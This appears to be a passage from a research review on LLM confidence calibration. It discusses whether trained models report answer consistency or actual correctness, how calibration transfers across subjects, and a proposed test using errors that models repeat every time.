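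Damani and colleagues did not test agreement among repeated answers as a measure of confidence, so they can't rule out that their model mainly learned to report its consistency. Results in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) make this plausible. When researchers moved from mathematics to factual questions, agreement still had an AUROC of 0.739 without any training, but its ECE rose to 0.322. Similarly, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared three confidence signals by fitting a correction on one dataset and applying it to others. Semantic uncertainty, which usually means how much repeated answers differ in meaning, carried over best.

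The trained model does not seem to have simply reported how often it would repeat an answer. If it had, its confidences in all the different answers to a question would have added up to about 100%. They did on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar questions they often added up to more. So the model was not reporting these frequencies exactly, though it may have been reporting inflated versions of them.

### Near and distant subjects

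In other studies, how well calibration transfers seems to depend partly on how much the new questions differ from those in training. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports only a marginal loss when a method fitted on TriviaQA was tested on two other datasets, including SciQ, a set of science questions. All three datasets consist of short factual questions. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu et al. (2026) found that probes meant to predict a stronger model's confidence transferred poorly between datasets, and they recommend using the probes only on questions like those in training.

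Training on a wider range of tasks may help calibration carry over. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that transfer worked best between tasks that call for similar kinds of thinking. But a calibrator trained on seven varied datasets had an expected calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, a test of AI agents that was not among them, compared with 0.142 for the best calibrator trained on GAIA itself. This result doesn't settle whether the calibrator had learned a general skill, because more varied training also makes a new subject more likely to resemble something familiar.

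*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that models can learn a "meta-skill" of turning internal uncertainty into reliable stated confidence, and that this skill carries over to other kinds of question. The researchers trained a model on tool use, with confidence targets taken from the results of its own repeated attempts, and tested it on chemistry. But if the model's internal uncertainty mostly reflects how much its answers vary between attempts, the skill would still fail when the model makes the same error each time.

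Leading models can also be poorly calibrated on a very unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to pick out the answer that a teenager had written. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, higher confidence went with more errors. Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with being right. DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% confidence almost regardless of the question. Stated confidence was a better clue to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right.

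### A test on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues came closest to separating consistency from correctness by studying errors that models repeat every time. Their probes detected these errors much better than chance when trained on trivia and tested on science questions, or the reverse. Checking whether a model's answers agree can't detect such errors, so the probes must have used something else that carried over between the two subjects.

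This seriously challenges the idea that only consistency transfers. But the probes were trained specifically on repeated errors, so they had to rely on a signal other than consistency, whereas ordinary calibration training includes many errors that consistency can reveal. Trivia and school science are also fairly similar, and none of the models had been trained with a calibration reward.

A better test would be to train a model with a calibration reward on some subjects, then measure its calibration on distant ones where models often give the same wrong answer every time. These could include common misconceptions, recently changed laws, and technical terms that mean something else in everyday speech. Researchers would draw perhaps 20 answers to each question and keep every question on which all 20 agreed, right or wrong. Keeping only the errors would make even a perfectly calibrated model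 look overconfident.

Suppose this leaves 200 questions, half of them answered correctly. A model that bases its confidence only on consistency might state 95% for all of them, giving an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0.45. If the model can detect its errors in some other way, its confidence should be lower on the wrong answers, and the AUROC should be well above 0.5.

The researchers should calculate the AUROC separately within each subject. Otherwise, a model could score well just by being less confident about law than about chemistry, even if it was equally confident in its right and wrong legal answers. They should also run the same test on a copy trained only for correctness and on a probe of each model. If the probes could distinguish right answers from wrong ones but stated confidence could not, the model would contain a usable signal that the reward had not trained it to express. If neither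 could, developers would need evidence from outside the model, such as a second model or a person who checks a sample of its answers.
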